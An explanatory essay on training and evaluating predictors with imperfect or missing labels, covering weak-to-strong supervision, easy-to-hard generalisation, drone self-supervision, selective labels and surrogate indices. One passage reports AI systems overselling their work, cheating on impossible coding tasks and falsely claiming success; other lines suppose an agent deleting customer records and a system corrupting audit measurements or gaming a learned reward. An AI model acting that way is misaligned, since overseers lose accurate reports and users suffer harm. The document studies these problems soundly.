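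A correct final label doesn't guarantee that a model learns the correct steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, proved that training on final answers works efficiently when correct intermediate steps give a clear advantage. Without that advantage, training may end up with a worse way of combining the steps. In the five-link chain, a wrong number of gallons almost always makes the final answer wrong. If the last question were whether Craig could afford a $5 toy, many wrong numbers would still lead to "yes", and training would reinforce the mistakes behind them.

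### What a chain of puzzles leaves out

Motwani and colleagues call their chains relatively artificial. The prompt lists every problem in order and specifies where each answer goes, so the model never has to decide what to do next. In METR's example of debugging a complex system, deciding what to do next is much of the work.

The goal of a chain is also fixed. In a real project, a customer may see a first version and ask for something different, which can make previously correct work wrong. An agent should sometimes stop and ask what the customer wants, but a chain with a single known answer never rewards asking.

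Another limit is that combining the labels of short tasks can give the wrong label for a long one. The known answer to a chain of problems is right because only a number passes between them. Real tasks interact in ways that their separate checks don't cover. Two changes to a program can each pass their own tests and still crash it together, so combining their "pass" labels would mislabel the whole. A test of the combined program would catch the crash, but someone would have to write it, and it would be a new check on a longer task.

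Side effects are even harder to label. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records while fixing the third of ten bugs. If the ten tests check only whether the bugs are fixed, they will all pass. Training on a mathematics chain can't teach a model to avoid this, because a wrong calculation damages only the answer.

### Training on easy problems for use on hard ones

Unlike composition, which produces a label for the long task, easy-to-hard training leaves the hard cases unlabelled. The developer relies on the model to apply what it learned from easy cases to hard ones, much as Hadsell's robot depended on distant trees resembling near ones.

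Early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models that trained on easy data with models that trained on hard data, testing both on hard questions. They measured how much of the benefit of hard data the easy data provided:

(score with easy data − score with no training labels) / (score with hard data − score with no training labels).

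The result was often between 70% and 100%. They concluded that easy data can be the better choice when labels for hard problems are expensive or full of errors. They also saw signs that the benefit may shrink when the test questions are much harder than the training questions.

Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, found that models trained to imitate solutions to easy problems often fail on hard ones. They instead trained a *verifier*, a model that judges solutions, on the easy problems, then used it to grade another model's attempts at hard problems without supplied answers. With labels only for difficulty levels 1 to 3, this method could beat both imitation and reinforcement learning with labels for all five levels. Judging a solution is often easier than producing one, so a verifier may remain useful on problems it couldn't solve itself. Zhang and colleagues' process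 reward models fit this pattern, since training on human labels for MATH solutions also helped them find errors in solutions to olympiad problems.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, were less optimistic. They suspected that earlier studies had misjudged which questions were easy, because people and language models find different things difficult. They therefore estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

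chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when ability is one unit higher. Human measures of difficulty often correlated only weakly with β. In MATH, for example, the correlation between β and the number of reasoning steps was −0.08.

The researchers then sorted each of six question sets into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Models improved less the further a group's difficulty was from that of the group they had trained on, and some ended up doing worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training on the easiest group helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly from the sixth group onwards.

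These findings conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than they appear to. If training on hard questions raises a score from 60% to 62% and training on easy ones raises it to 61.6%, the easy data provides 80% of the benefit by Hase's measure but a gain of only 1.6 points by Kordi's. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Kordi and colleagues found that training on any one group of questions led to almost no improvement on the others. Their training sets were also small. Each was a tenth of the data, which is 117 questions for ARC and about 76 for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. That may be too few to teach much to a model that has already had extensive training.

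The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares several methods on tasks that require following a procedure, such as planning. After training on easier cases, models did better on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, performance barely changed or got worse. A model that has learned to make three-step plans may manage five steps but fail at a three-step plan in an unfamiliar format. Real long tasks often differ from short ones in form as well as length.

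### Tasks without a crisp answer

All these experiments use questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could measure whether the training had worked. Jan Leike calls such tasks *crisp* and distinguishes them from *fuzzy* ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms, based on his work. A crisp task, such as a proof, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they might over what a research paper implies.

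Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down exact rules. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call these *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. Training a model on human ratings of these tasks teaches it to make the mistakes that people fail to notice.

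Leike's talk contains some evidence that generalizing from easier tasks is harder when the target task is fuzzy. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues trained large models on labels from smaller ones. The large models did better than the small ones on ordinary language tests, but hardly any better at predicting which of two chatbot answers was preferable, the task he cared about most.

Another of their experiments tested whether training on artificial flaws prepares a model to find real ones. People inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and the researchers trained a critic model to point them out. The critic became much better at finding new bugs of the same kind. The researchers then asked people to judge code containing the model's own natural mistakes, and checked their judgements against hidden tests. People who had the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was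 small enough to be due to chance, and Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'".

Long work probably involves more fuzzy judgement than short work. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues this for software projects. Work that depends on fuzzy judgement is hard to grade, so the long tasks that get into benchmarks are unusually clear-cut.

Models may also behave differently when a task becomes too hard for them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. A model has little need to cheat or falsely claim success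 on a problem it can solve, so easy training cases may contain almost no examples to label.

Bowkis and colleagues consider what a developer could do for fuzzy research tasks. Suppose the developer wants an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. The developer could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are easy to check. Success would show that the system understands those tests. But if the tests don't measure honesty well, it may have learned little about how to design a better one, and a developer who can't judge new designs couldn't find out.

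Breaking the fuzzy task into smaller questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the answers still have to be combined. In a mathematics chain, the adapters specify exactly how to combine them. But suppose ten studies all suggest that a new AI system isn't pursuing a hidden goal, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-generated studies are especially likely to share errors, because the same model may have produced them all.

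They suggest measuring transfer on tasks where the supervisor can't clearly judge the answer but someone else knows it. A non-expert could supervise work that an expert then grades, or a model could attempt a research problem that scientists solved after its training data ends. Either test would show whether training on easier tasks had helped, at least for questions that an expert can judge or that research has since settled.

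## Wrong labels and missing labels

In practice, a trusted check labels some cases wrongly and leaves some important ones unlabelled. Random errors largely cancel out over many examples, but a predictor trained on the labels will learn any consistent error. Missing labels do the most harm when the system's own behaviour determines which cases the check can label.

### Learning from a noisy check

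Hadsell's classifier and ALTER were both more accurate than the labels they trained on. De Croon's small model shows how this can happen. In the model, a drone estimates its height t by multiplying a second sensor's reading x_f by a number a. The drone never observes t, so it learns a from the trusted sensor's reading x_g, which is t plus independent noise of variance σ_g².

With enough data, the trusted sensor's noise cancels out. If the height has a variance σ_t² of 6.25 and both sensors have a noise variance of 1, the learned estimate a·x_f has an expected squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.00 for the trusted sensor. The learned estimate has a lower error because it discounts extreme readings, while the drone uses the trusted sensor's readings without adjusting them.

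Combining the two estimates reduces the error further, because the noise in one sensor is independent of the noise in the other. De Croon's drone uses the weighted average

t̂ = (σ_g² · a·x_f + s² · x_g) / (σ_g² + s²),

where s² is its estimate of the error variance of a·x_f. The noisier one estimate seems, the more weight the other gets. The drone knows σ_g² but can't measure s² directly, since that would require the true height. It uses the variance of a·x_f among moments when the trusted sensor gives nearly the same reading.

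De Croon simulated four cases:

| Variance of height, σ_t² | Trusted sensor's noise, σ_g² | Second sensor's noise, σ_f² | Squared error, trusted sensor alone | Squared error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 6.25 | 1 | 16 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Combining increases the error in the second row because the drone gives the learned estimate too much weight. When σ_f² is 16, a is only 0.28, so the estimate stays near zero whatever the height. De Croon's equations measure precision by how little the estimate varies, so they give an s² of 1.33 when its real error is 4.49. In the first row, s² is 1.38 and the real error is 0.86. The learned estimate therefore gets about the same weight in both rows (0.42 in the first and 0.43 in the second), although its real error is about five times larger in the second. If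 all three variances were known, combining could reduce the error in the second row to 0.82.

With σ_t² at 6.25 and σ_g² at 1, combining stops helping once σ_f² exceeds 11.57. De Croon's conclusion describes this as a standard deviation more than ten times the trusted sensor's. But 11.57 is a variance, so the ratio of standard deviations is 3.4. If the height varies no more than the trusted sensor's noise, combining always helps. In the last row, the second sensor is nearly useless and the combined estimate is close to zero, the usual height. That is still a better guess than one noisy reading, but the advantage would disappear if the drone moved somewhere with more varied heights.

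De Croon also tested the method on data from a real drone with sonar, which measures height from echoes, and a barometer, which measures air pressure. With sonar as the trusted sensor, the average error was 22 cm for the sonar, 20 cm for the learned barometer estimate and 17 cm for the two combined. With the barometer as the trusted sensor, the errors were 15 cm for the barometer, 19 cm for the learned sonar estimate and 14 cm for the two combined. The gain from combining them was small but appeared in at least 98 of 100 repetitions in both cases. De Croon had set the trusted sensor's noise level using a motion-tracking system, which a drone flying elsewhere wouldn't have.

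### Errors that more data reproduces

The sonar in De Croon's test was almost exactly right on average. Suppose it had read 20 cm too high everywhere. Its random errors had a standard deviation of 29 cm, so averaging 100 independent readings would reduce them to about 3 cm, and averaging 10,000 to 0.3 cm, but the 20 cm error would remain. Height estimates learned from the barometer would have the same error, and the close agreement between the two sensors would wrongly suggest that both were accurate.

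Whether a predictor copies an error in its labels depends partly on its inputs. If the sonar reads high only over thick carpet, a predictor that uses camera images can learn to recognise carpet and reproduce the error there. A predictor that uses a barometer can't detect carpet, so the error can be close to random noise for it, and it would learn a smaller error spread over every kind of floor.

Researchers have studied this in language models by using a weak model as the check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the OpenAI experiments that Leike discussed in his talk. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels.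 They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could achieve. Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

The student is the large model trained on the weak labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling. A student that only matches its supervisor has recovered none of it.

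On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

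Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term helped less, or made results worse, when the supervisor and student were similar in size. For chess, training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, worked better. That method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on chatbot preferences.

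The student can do better than its labels because it already knows much of what it needs from earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to perform. But it is still learning to predict the supervisor's answers, so with unlimited data it should eventually copy the supervisor's mistakes too, and the gap recovered would fall to zero. On the chatbot task, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment required correct answers. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a mathematical analysis of small networks, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) also found that with plenty of data, the student corrects its supervisor's errors early in training but can get worse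 with further training.

Burns and colleagues also tested labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. In one experiment, the student could reproduce its supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the set was as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student did much better than its labels.

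In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could simply copy it. The average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and from around 80% to about 5% with the added reward for confidence. This matters because they expect future models to be very good at predicting what people would say, and such a model could learn to repeat human mistakes instead of giving its own best answer.

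### Mistakes that supervisor and learner share

A mathematical analysis by Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, makes the role of imitable errors exact for a simple kind of learner. Their student can represent only certain patterns and learns the closest match to its labels. Its expected squared error is

student's error = A + inherited error,

where A is the error it would have even with perfect labels. The inherited error is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, and the rest disappears in training.

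Li and Cai (2026) describe two situations in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen, for example, if A were 2 and the student could represent 1 of the 5 units of error in the first situation and 4 in the second. A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better choice if the student can't represent most of its mistakes. The result covers linear learners, not the full training of a large neural network. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), another analysis of linear learners, reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that whatever the supervisor can't represent also limits the student, because to match the labels the student has to give up information it could have learned.

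In language models, researchers can measure how far two models make the same mistakes. Simple agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. A better measure is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined version that also accounts for the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

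Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. On average, the student started at 75.1% accuracy, and its supervisor scored 4.1 points higher. Training on the supervisor's labels raised the student's accuracy by 7.4 points, while training on correct answers raised it by 11.2. These averages correspond to recovering about 46% of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct answers. Students gained less on tasks where their mistakes resembled the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. But similar models also tend to have similar accuracy, which leaves the student less to gain. When Goel and colleagues adjusted for the difference in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained statistically significant.

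Part of the gain came from knowledge that the student lacked. The supervisor correctly answered some questions that the large model got wrong even after training on correct answers. The student, trained on the supervisor's labels instead, got 42.2% of these questions right. A supervisor with different strengths can therefore teach a more capable model something new as well as bring out what it already knows.

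Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes. If this continues, developers will find it harder to choose a supervisor whose errors differ from the student's. Similar mistakes also make the common practice of using one model to judge another less reliable. When Qwen2.5-72B judged free-text answers, it marked 71% of those from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that proving a cause would require making models less similar without making them less capable.

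Adding more judges doesn't necessarily expose a shared mistake. If three sensors all read 10 cm too high, their readings match those of three accurate sensors at a height 10 cm greater. Li and Cai show that, similarly, disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ but not the part they have in common. In one of their examples, the same unlabelled data are consistent with two possible sets of true answers. Training on a certain supervisor's labels produces a student that is worse than the supervisor if one set is true and better if the other is. No amount of unlabelled data can determine which set is true, but some labels from a more accurate source can.

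*Trust Functions* (2026) instead learns which weak labels to trust. It warns that under distribution shift, labels can be confidently wrong and training can fail entirely. Dropping doubtful labels removes some of the errors, but it may also remove most of the difficult cases, leaving the predictor with few of them to learn from.

### Labels that the system's own behaviour removes

Nava and colleagues' mask stopped unknown labels from distorting their robot's training, but it couldn't supply the missing labels. In van Hecke and colleagues' study, a drone with two cameras uses stereo vision to learn to judge its distance from walls with only one camera. The stereo check covers the distances that matter, but when the drone flies by stereo vision, it turns away before a wall gets close, so it rarely records images of close walls.

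The researchers compared three ways of collecting the training data in a simulated room measuring 10 by 10 metres. Each run began with one minute of stereo flight, followed by four more minutes of learning under one of these arrangements:

- **Abrupt switch:** stereo vision kept control until the test began.
- **Mixed control:** stereo vision chose the action 25% of the time, and the learned estimate chose it otherwise.
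- **Training wheels:** the learned estimate flew the drone, and stereo vision took over only when it got too close to an obstacle.

In the five-minute test that followed, the drone flew on the learned estimate. Stereo vision again took over if it got too close, and the researchers counted these overrides as likely collisions. The averages are from 30 runs of each arrangement:

| Arrangement during learning | Overrides in the test | Turns in the test |
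|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch | 25.1 | 42.8 |
| Mixed control | 10.7 | 41.4 |
| Training wheels | 4.3 | 40.4 |

After an abrupt switch, the drone's errors took it closer to the walls than it had usually flown under stereo vision. This is the feedback-induced data bias that the researchers had set out to handle. With training wheels, the drone had already made such errors during learning, while stereo vision was still labelling every image. Mixed control provided fewer close views because stereo vision sometimes turned the drone away early. The drone made about the same number of turns under each arrangement, so it didn't avoid walls simply by turning more often.

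The researchers then flew a real drone in a 5-by-5-metre room, using only the training-wheels arrangement. In ten flights, it needed an average of three overrides during the test and explored less of the room than it did with stereo vision. The team had taped the walls to add enough texture for reliable stereo measurements, so the result doesn't show what would happen beside a blank wall, where the labels might be wrong.

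Missing cases make both learning and measuring accuracy harder. On recorded video, the learned estimate detected 96% of the images in which an obstacle was too close, but in the real flights it detected only 47%. The researchers had accepted many more false alarms in the video test, which explains part of the difference. But a drone that detects a wall in time turns away and never records the close view, so the close images in its log come mainly from its failures. The 47% is therefore a poor measure of how often the drone would detect a wall in time.

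Courts face the same difficulty. A court can learn whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases that person beforehand. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses this example to describe data in which people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical written records. The judge jails 40 who seem evasive in court and releases 60, of whom 6 fail to return. A program trained on the records and outcomes of the released defendants will predict a 10% risk for all 100. If half of the jailed defendants would also have failed to return, the real figure is 26%, and a court that relied on the prediction to release everyone would see 26 failures instead of 10. Collecting more cases from the same judge would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around the 10% estimate.

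If the record included how defendants behaved in court, statisticians could give extra weight to the few evasive defendants whom judges released. That method fails if judges released no evasive defendants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail in that case, even when the data include everything the judge knew.

Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar group. Researchers know what happened to all 90, so they can let the program choose 10 of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. This gives a fair test without guessing anyone's behaviour, provided the two judges hear similar cases. It still gives no information about the 10 people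 even the lenient judge jailed. The problem remains current for AI systems that advise on such decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that this is because the evidence for judging a new system comes from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

### Thirty misses in a row

A predictor that checks repeatedly can seem much safer than it is. In an example from van Hecke and colleagues, a drone flies towards a wall at 0.5 metres per second and takes 30 images a second. It should recognise the wall as too close from 1.5 metres and has to do so by 1 metre. That gives it one second, or 30 images. If it misses the wall in 5% of images and each miss is independent, the chance of missing it in all 30 is

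0.05³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

By this reasoning, even a drone that missed the wall in 70% of images would hit it only about twice in 100,000 approaches.

But consecutive images are nearly identical, so whatever caused one miss will probably cause the next. Van Hecke and colleagues suppose that each verdict repeats the previous one with probability 0.8 and is otherwise made afresh. After a miss, the chance of another is then

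0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81.

The paper's formula raises 0.81 to the power 29, which gives 0.0022, but the printed figure, 0.0018, is 0.81 to the power 30. The formula applies if the drone has already missed the wall in the first of the 30 images, and the printed figure applies if it correctly judged the way clear just before the wall came within range and then kept repeating that verdict. Either way, the drone misses the wall in about 2 approaches in 1,000. If the first of the 30 verdicts is always fresh, the chance of missing the wall is 0.05 × 0.81²⁹, or about 1 in 9,000, which is still far higher than 10⁻³⁹.

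At a miss rate of 0.0018, the drone would fail to detect a wall about once in 560 approaches. The real drone made about four approaches a minute under stereo control, so at that pace it would hit a wall roughly every two and a quarter hours.

Better image recognition would hardly reduce this risk. The chance that all 30 verdicts repeat the one before is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.0012, so the drone would still hit the wall about once in 800 approaches even if every fresh verdict were right. A different kind of evidence, such as a sonar reading, would help more because it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the camera.

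The real dependence may be stronger than in this model. If the learned estimate can't recognise glass, it will probably miss a glass wall in every image, however many there are. If 1% of the walls are glass, the chance of missing a wall is then close to 1%. Missing labels make this failure more likely, because a predictor that has never trained on close views of glass may get all of them wrong.

### Overrides, audits and exploration

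An override both prevents an accident and provides a missing label. This works for the drone because stereo vision can still measure the distance while there is time to turn. A bank can't do the same with a two-year loan, since it will already have lost money by the time it learns of a default. The override also has to keep working, and the drone's override needs both cameras. Van Hecke and colleagues wanted the drone to fly safely after losing one, so the override would fail exactly when the drone had to rely on the learned estimate. They suggest making the drone turn earlier when it uses one camera, which keeps it among more familiar views but out of part of the room.

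*Random audits* apply the trusted check to a random sample of cases, including those predicted to be safe. Suppose a predictor flags 100 of 1,000 cases for checking and passes the other 900. If auditors check 45 of the 900 at random and find 2 mistakes, the best estimate is that the predictor wrongly passed 40 cases in total, with a wide 95% interval of about 5 to 135.

Auditors have to check many cases to show that mistakes are rare. If they check n cases and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. They need about 300 cases without a mistake to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. The cases also have to be independent, so 300 consecutive images of one wall may provide hardly more evidence than one image.

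Auditors can use the original check to fill in missing labels, but not to find the check's own systematic errors. To find those, they need a more accurate check, such as the motion-tracking system in De Croon's test. Li and Cai found that choosing between weak supervisors may not take many of these more accurate labels. In their analysis, the number needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, rather than on the student's complexity. Even an accurate audit may fail if the system can deliberately corrupt the measurements the audit relies on.

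Audits still can't provide an outcome that never happened. The only way to learn whether jailed defendants would have returned is to release some defendants the judge would have jailed. This is called *exploration*, which means choosing an action partly for the information it will provide. Nava and colleagues' robot could explore easily by backing away from each obstacle and driving up to it again. A bank would have to lend to people it expects to default, and a court would have to accept that some of those it released might not come back or might hurt someone.

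They could limit the harm by exploring only borderline cases, but they would then learn little about the people they consider most risky. The training-wheels arrangement avoids much of this dilemma. The drone's own errors take it close to the walls, where it needs labels, and stereo vision stops it before it crashes. Exploration is safest where the trusted check can still prevent harm, so it is hardest to justify for distant outcomes, which nobody can check until the harm has happened.

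## Short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes, and what optimising them does

Researchers who can't wait for a distant outcome sometimes measure an earlier one instead. A cancer trial may track whether tumours shrink because survival takes years to observe, and schools may use test scores as a stand-in for pupils' later earnings. A predictor trained on past records can estimate the later outcomes from these surrogates.

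### What a surrogate has to capture

Even when a surrogate predicts the outcome well, judging a treatment by its effect on the surrogate can lead to the wrong conclusion. People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than other people, but taking away their lighters wouldn't protect them.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, therefore proposed a strict requirement. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let W be 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for the others, S the surrogate, Y the long-term outcome and X what researchers knew about each person beforehand, such as age. The condition known as the Prentice criterion is

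P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X).

The criterion holds if, once we know the short-term measure, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the long-term outcome. Suppose two similar patients have equally small tumours after six months, and only one of them took the drug. If the criterion holds, they have the same chance of being alive in five years. If the drug also damages the heart, the treated patient's chance is lower, so the criterion fails.

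Researchers could test the criterion if they had data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people, but then they would have little need for a surrogate. Usually, one dataset records the treatment and another records the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surrogate Index* that researchers can't use such data to test whether the criterion holds.

### Building a surrogate index

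A single measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Smaller classes, for example, may raise pupils' later earnings through social skills that a mathematics test doesn't measure. Athey and colleagues combine several short-term measures into one prediction, the *surrogate index*. The calculation has three steps:

1. In past records, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term measures and people's background: μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
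2. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment, whose long-term outcomes are still unknown.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

If the model is a weighted sum with weights γ_1, γ_2 and so on, the result is

predicted effect = γ_1 × (effect on S_1) + γ_2 × (effect on S_2) + …

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In past records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The index then predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 percentage points.

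The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold. First, the treatment and control groups must be alike apart from the treatment, once researchers adjust for background. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the short-term measures must together satisfy the Prentice criterion. Third, people with the same measures and background must have the same outcomes in the experiment as in the records, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. Comparability would fail if employers had stopped caring about exam results since the records were made, because the old weights would no longer apply. This is distribution shift between the people in the records and those in the experiment.

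### Tests on job training and at Netflix

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside County assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had nine years of data on their jobs and earnings. Over those years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

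To see whether anyone could have predicted this sooner, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results. They fitted the index to records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. Using only the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index came close to the nine-year result. The standard error was also 35% smaller, because the index leaves out the luck that affects people's jobs in later years.

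The early effect was larger than the later one, so assuming it would last would have been too optimistic. The places also differed, since Riverside urged people to take any job while the others put more emphasis on training. But the outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, and a sixth of those were the six quarters used to make the prediction. Athey and colleagues also needed the nine-year results to find out that six quarters were enough. They hope researchers will build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies and could be used for new programmes of the same kind.

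Technology companies have far more experiments to learn from. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of Netflix's tests to predict the average result over 63 days for 1,098 versions. The index used only earlier values of the same metric. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, calls this kind of stand-in an "autosurrogate". The simplest form is the short-run effect, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor.

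The index and the full test agreed about 95% of the time on whether a version had a statistically significant effect. But about 79% of the full tests found no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have matched them 79% of the time. The true agreement may also be a little lower than 95%. The index found significant effects in about 13.5% of cases and the full tests in about 21%, so the two must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases.

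More important for launch decisions, 79% of the versions that Netflix would have launched using the index also qualified after 63 days, and the index identified 65% of all the versions that qualified then. Using the index, Netflix would not have launched any version that was significantly harmful in the full test. To find as many good versions as before, it would need about 1.54 (1/0.65) times as many experiments. Two-week tests would allow up to four times as many, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that faster testing is probably worth the missed successes.

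However, the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so some of the agreement comes from that overlap. Two months is also fairly short for a long-term outcome, and the study couldn't show whether a change makes people cancel their subscriptions two years later.

### A harmful path that the measure misses

Suppose a treatment adds 10 points to a short-term measure. In past data, each of those points goes with 0.5 points of the long-term outcome, so the index predicts a gain of 5. But the treatment also does 8 points of harm by a separate path that doesn't affect the measure:

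true effect = 0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3.

Because the error is systematic, more data would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. They could instead assume a limit on the size of any effect that bypasses the short-term measure. If the estimate based on the measure is 5 and they are sure that the bypassing effect lies between −8 and +8, the true effect lies between −3 and +13. Athey and colleagues derive formal bounds like these. They also show that if the outcome can take any value and no limit is assumed, the data can't rule out any effect.

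The index can also fail because of a hidden cause. Motivated people may find work quickly and stay in work longer, so an index built from past records will attribute some of the effect of motivation to the early job. A programme that finds early jobs for less motivated people will then achieve less than the index predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such causes leads to overestimates, and that a change may raise users' short-term engagement while making more of them eventually leave. Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for a gain in the surrogate alongside a loss in the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the index for cases with hidden causes.

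Heart patients died because doctors relied on a surrogate that failed. After a heart attack, many people have extra, irregular heartbeats, and doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs improved the surrogate as intended. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) died over an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

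*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, puts the risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm at 3.6 times as high with the drugs as without them, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 7.9. The drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had expected them to prevent. The mechanism was still unknown when the trial's results came out, so nobody could have built an index that included it.

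The review adds that doctors later applied the trial's result too widely, to people with other heart conditions who had never had a heart attack. This was also a comparability error, even though the trial had measured deaths directly.

### When a system searches for a high score

People designed the job programme and the Netflix versions without trying to exploit an index. An AI system in training, however, produces the "treatments" itself. If a learned predictor supplies the reward, training reinforces whatever raises the prediction, including anything that raises it without improving the outcome.

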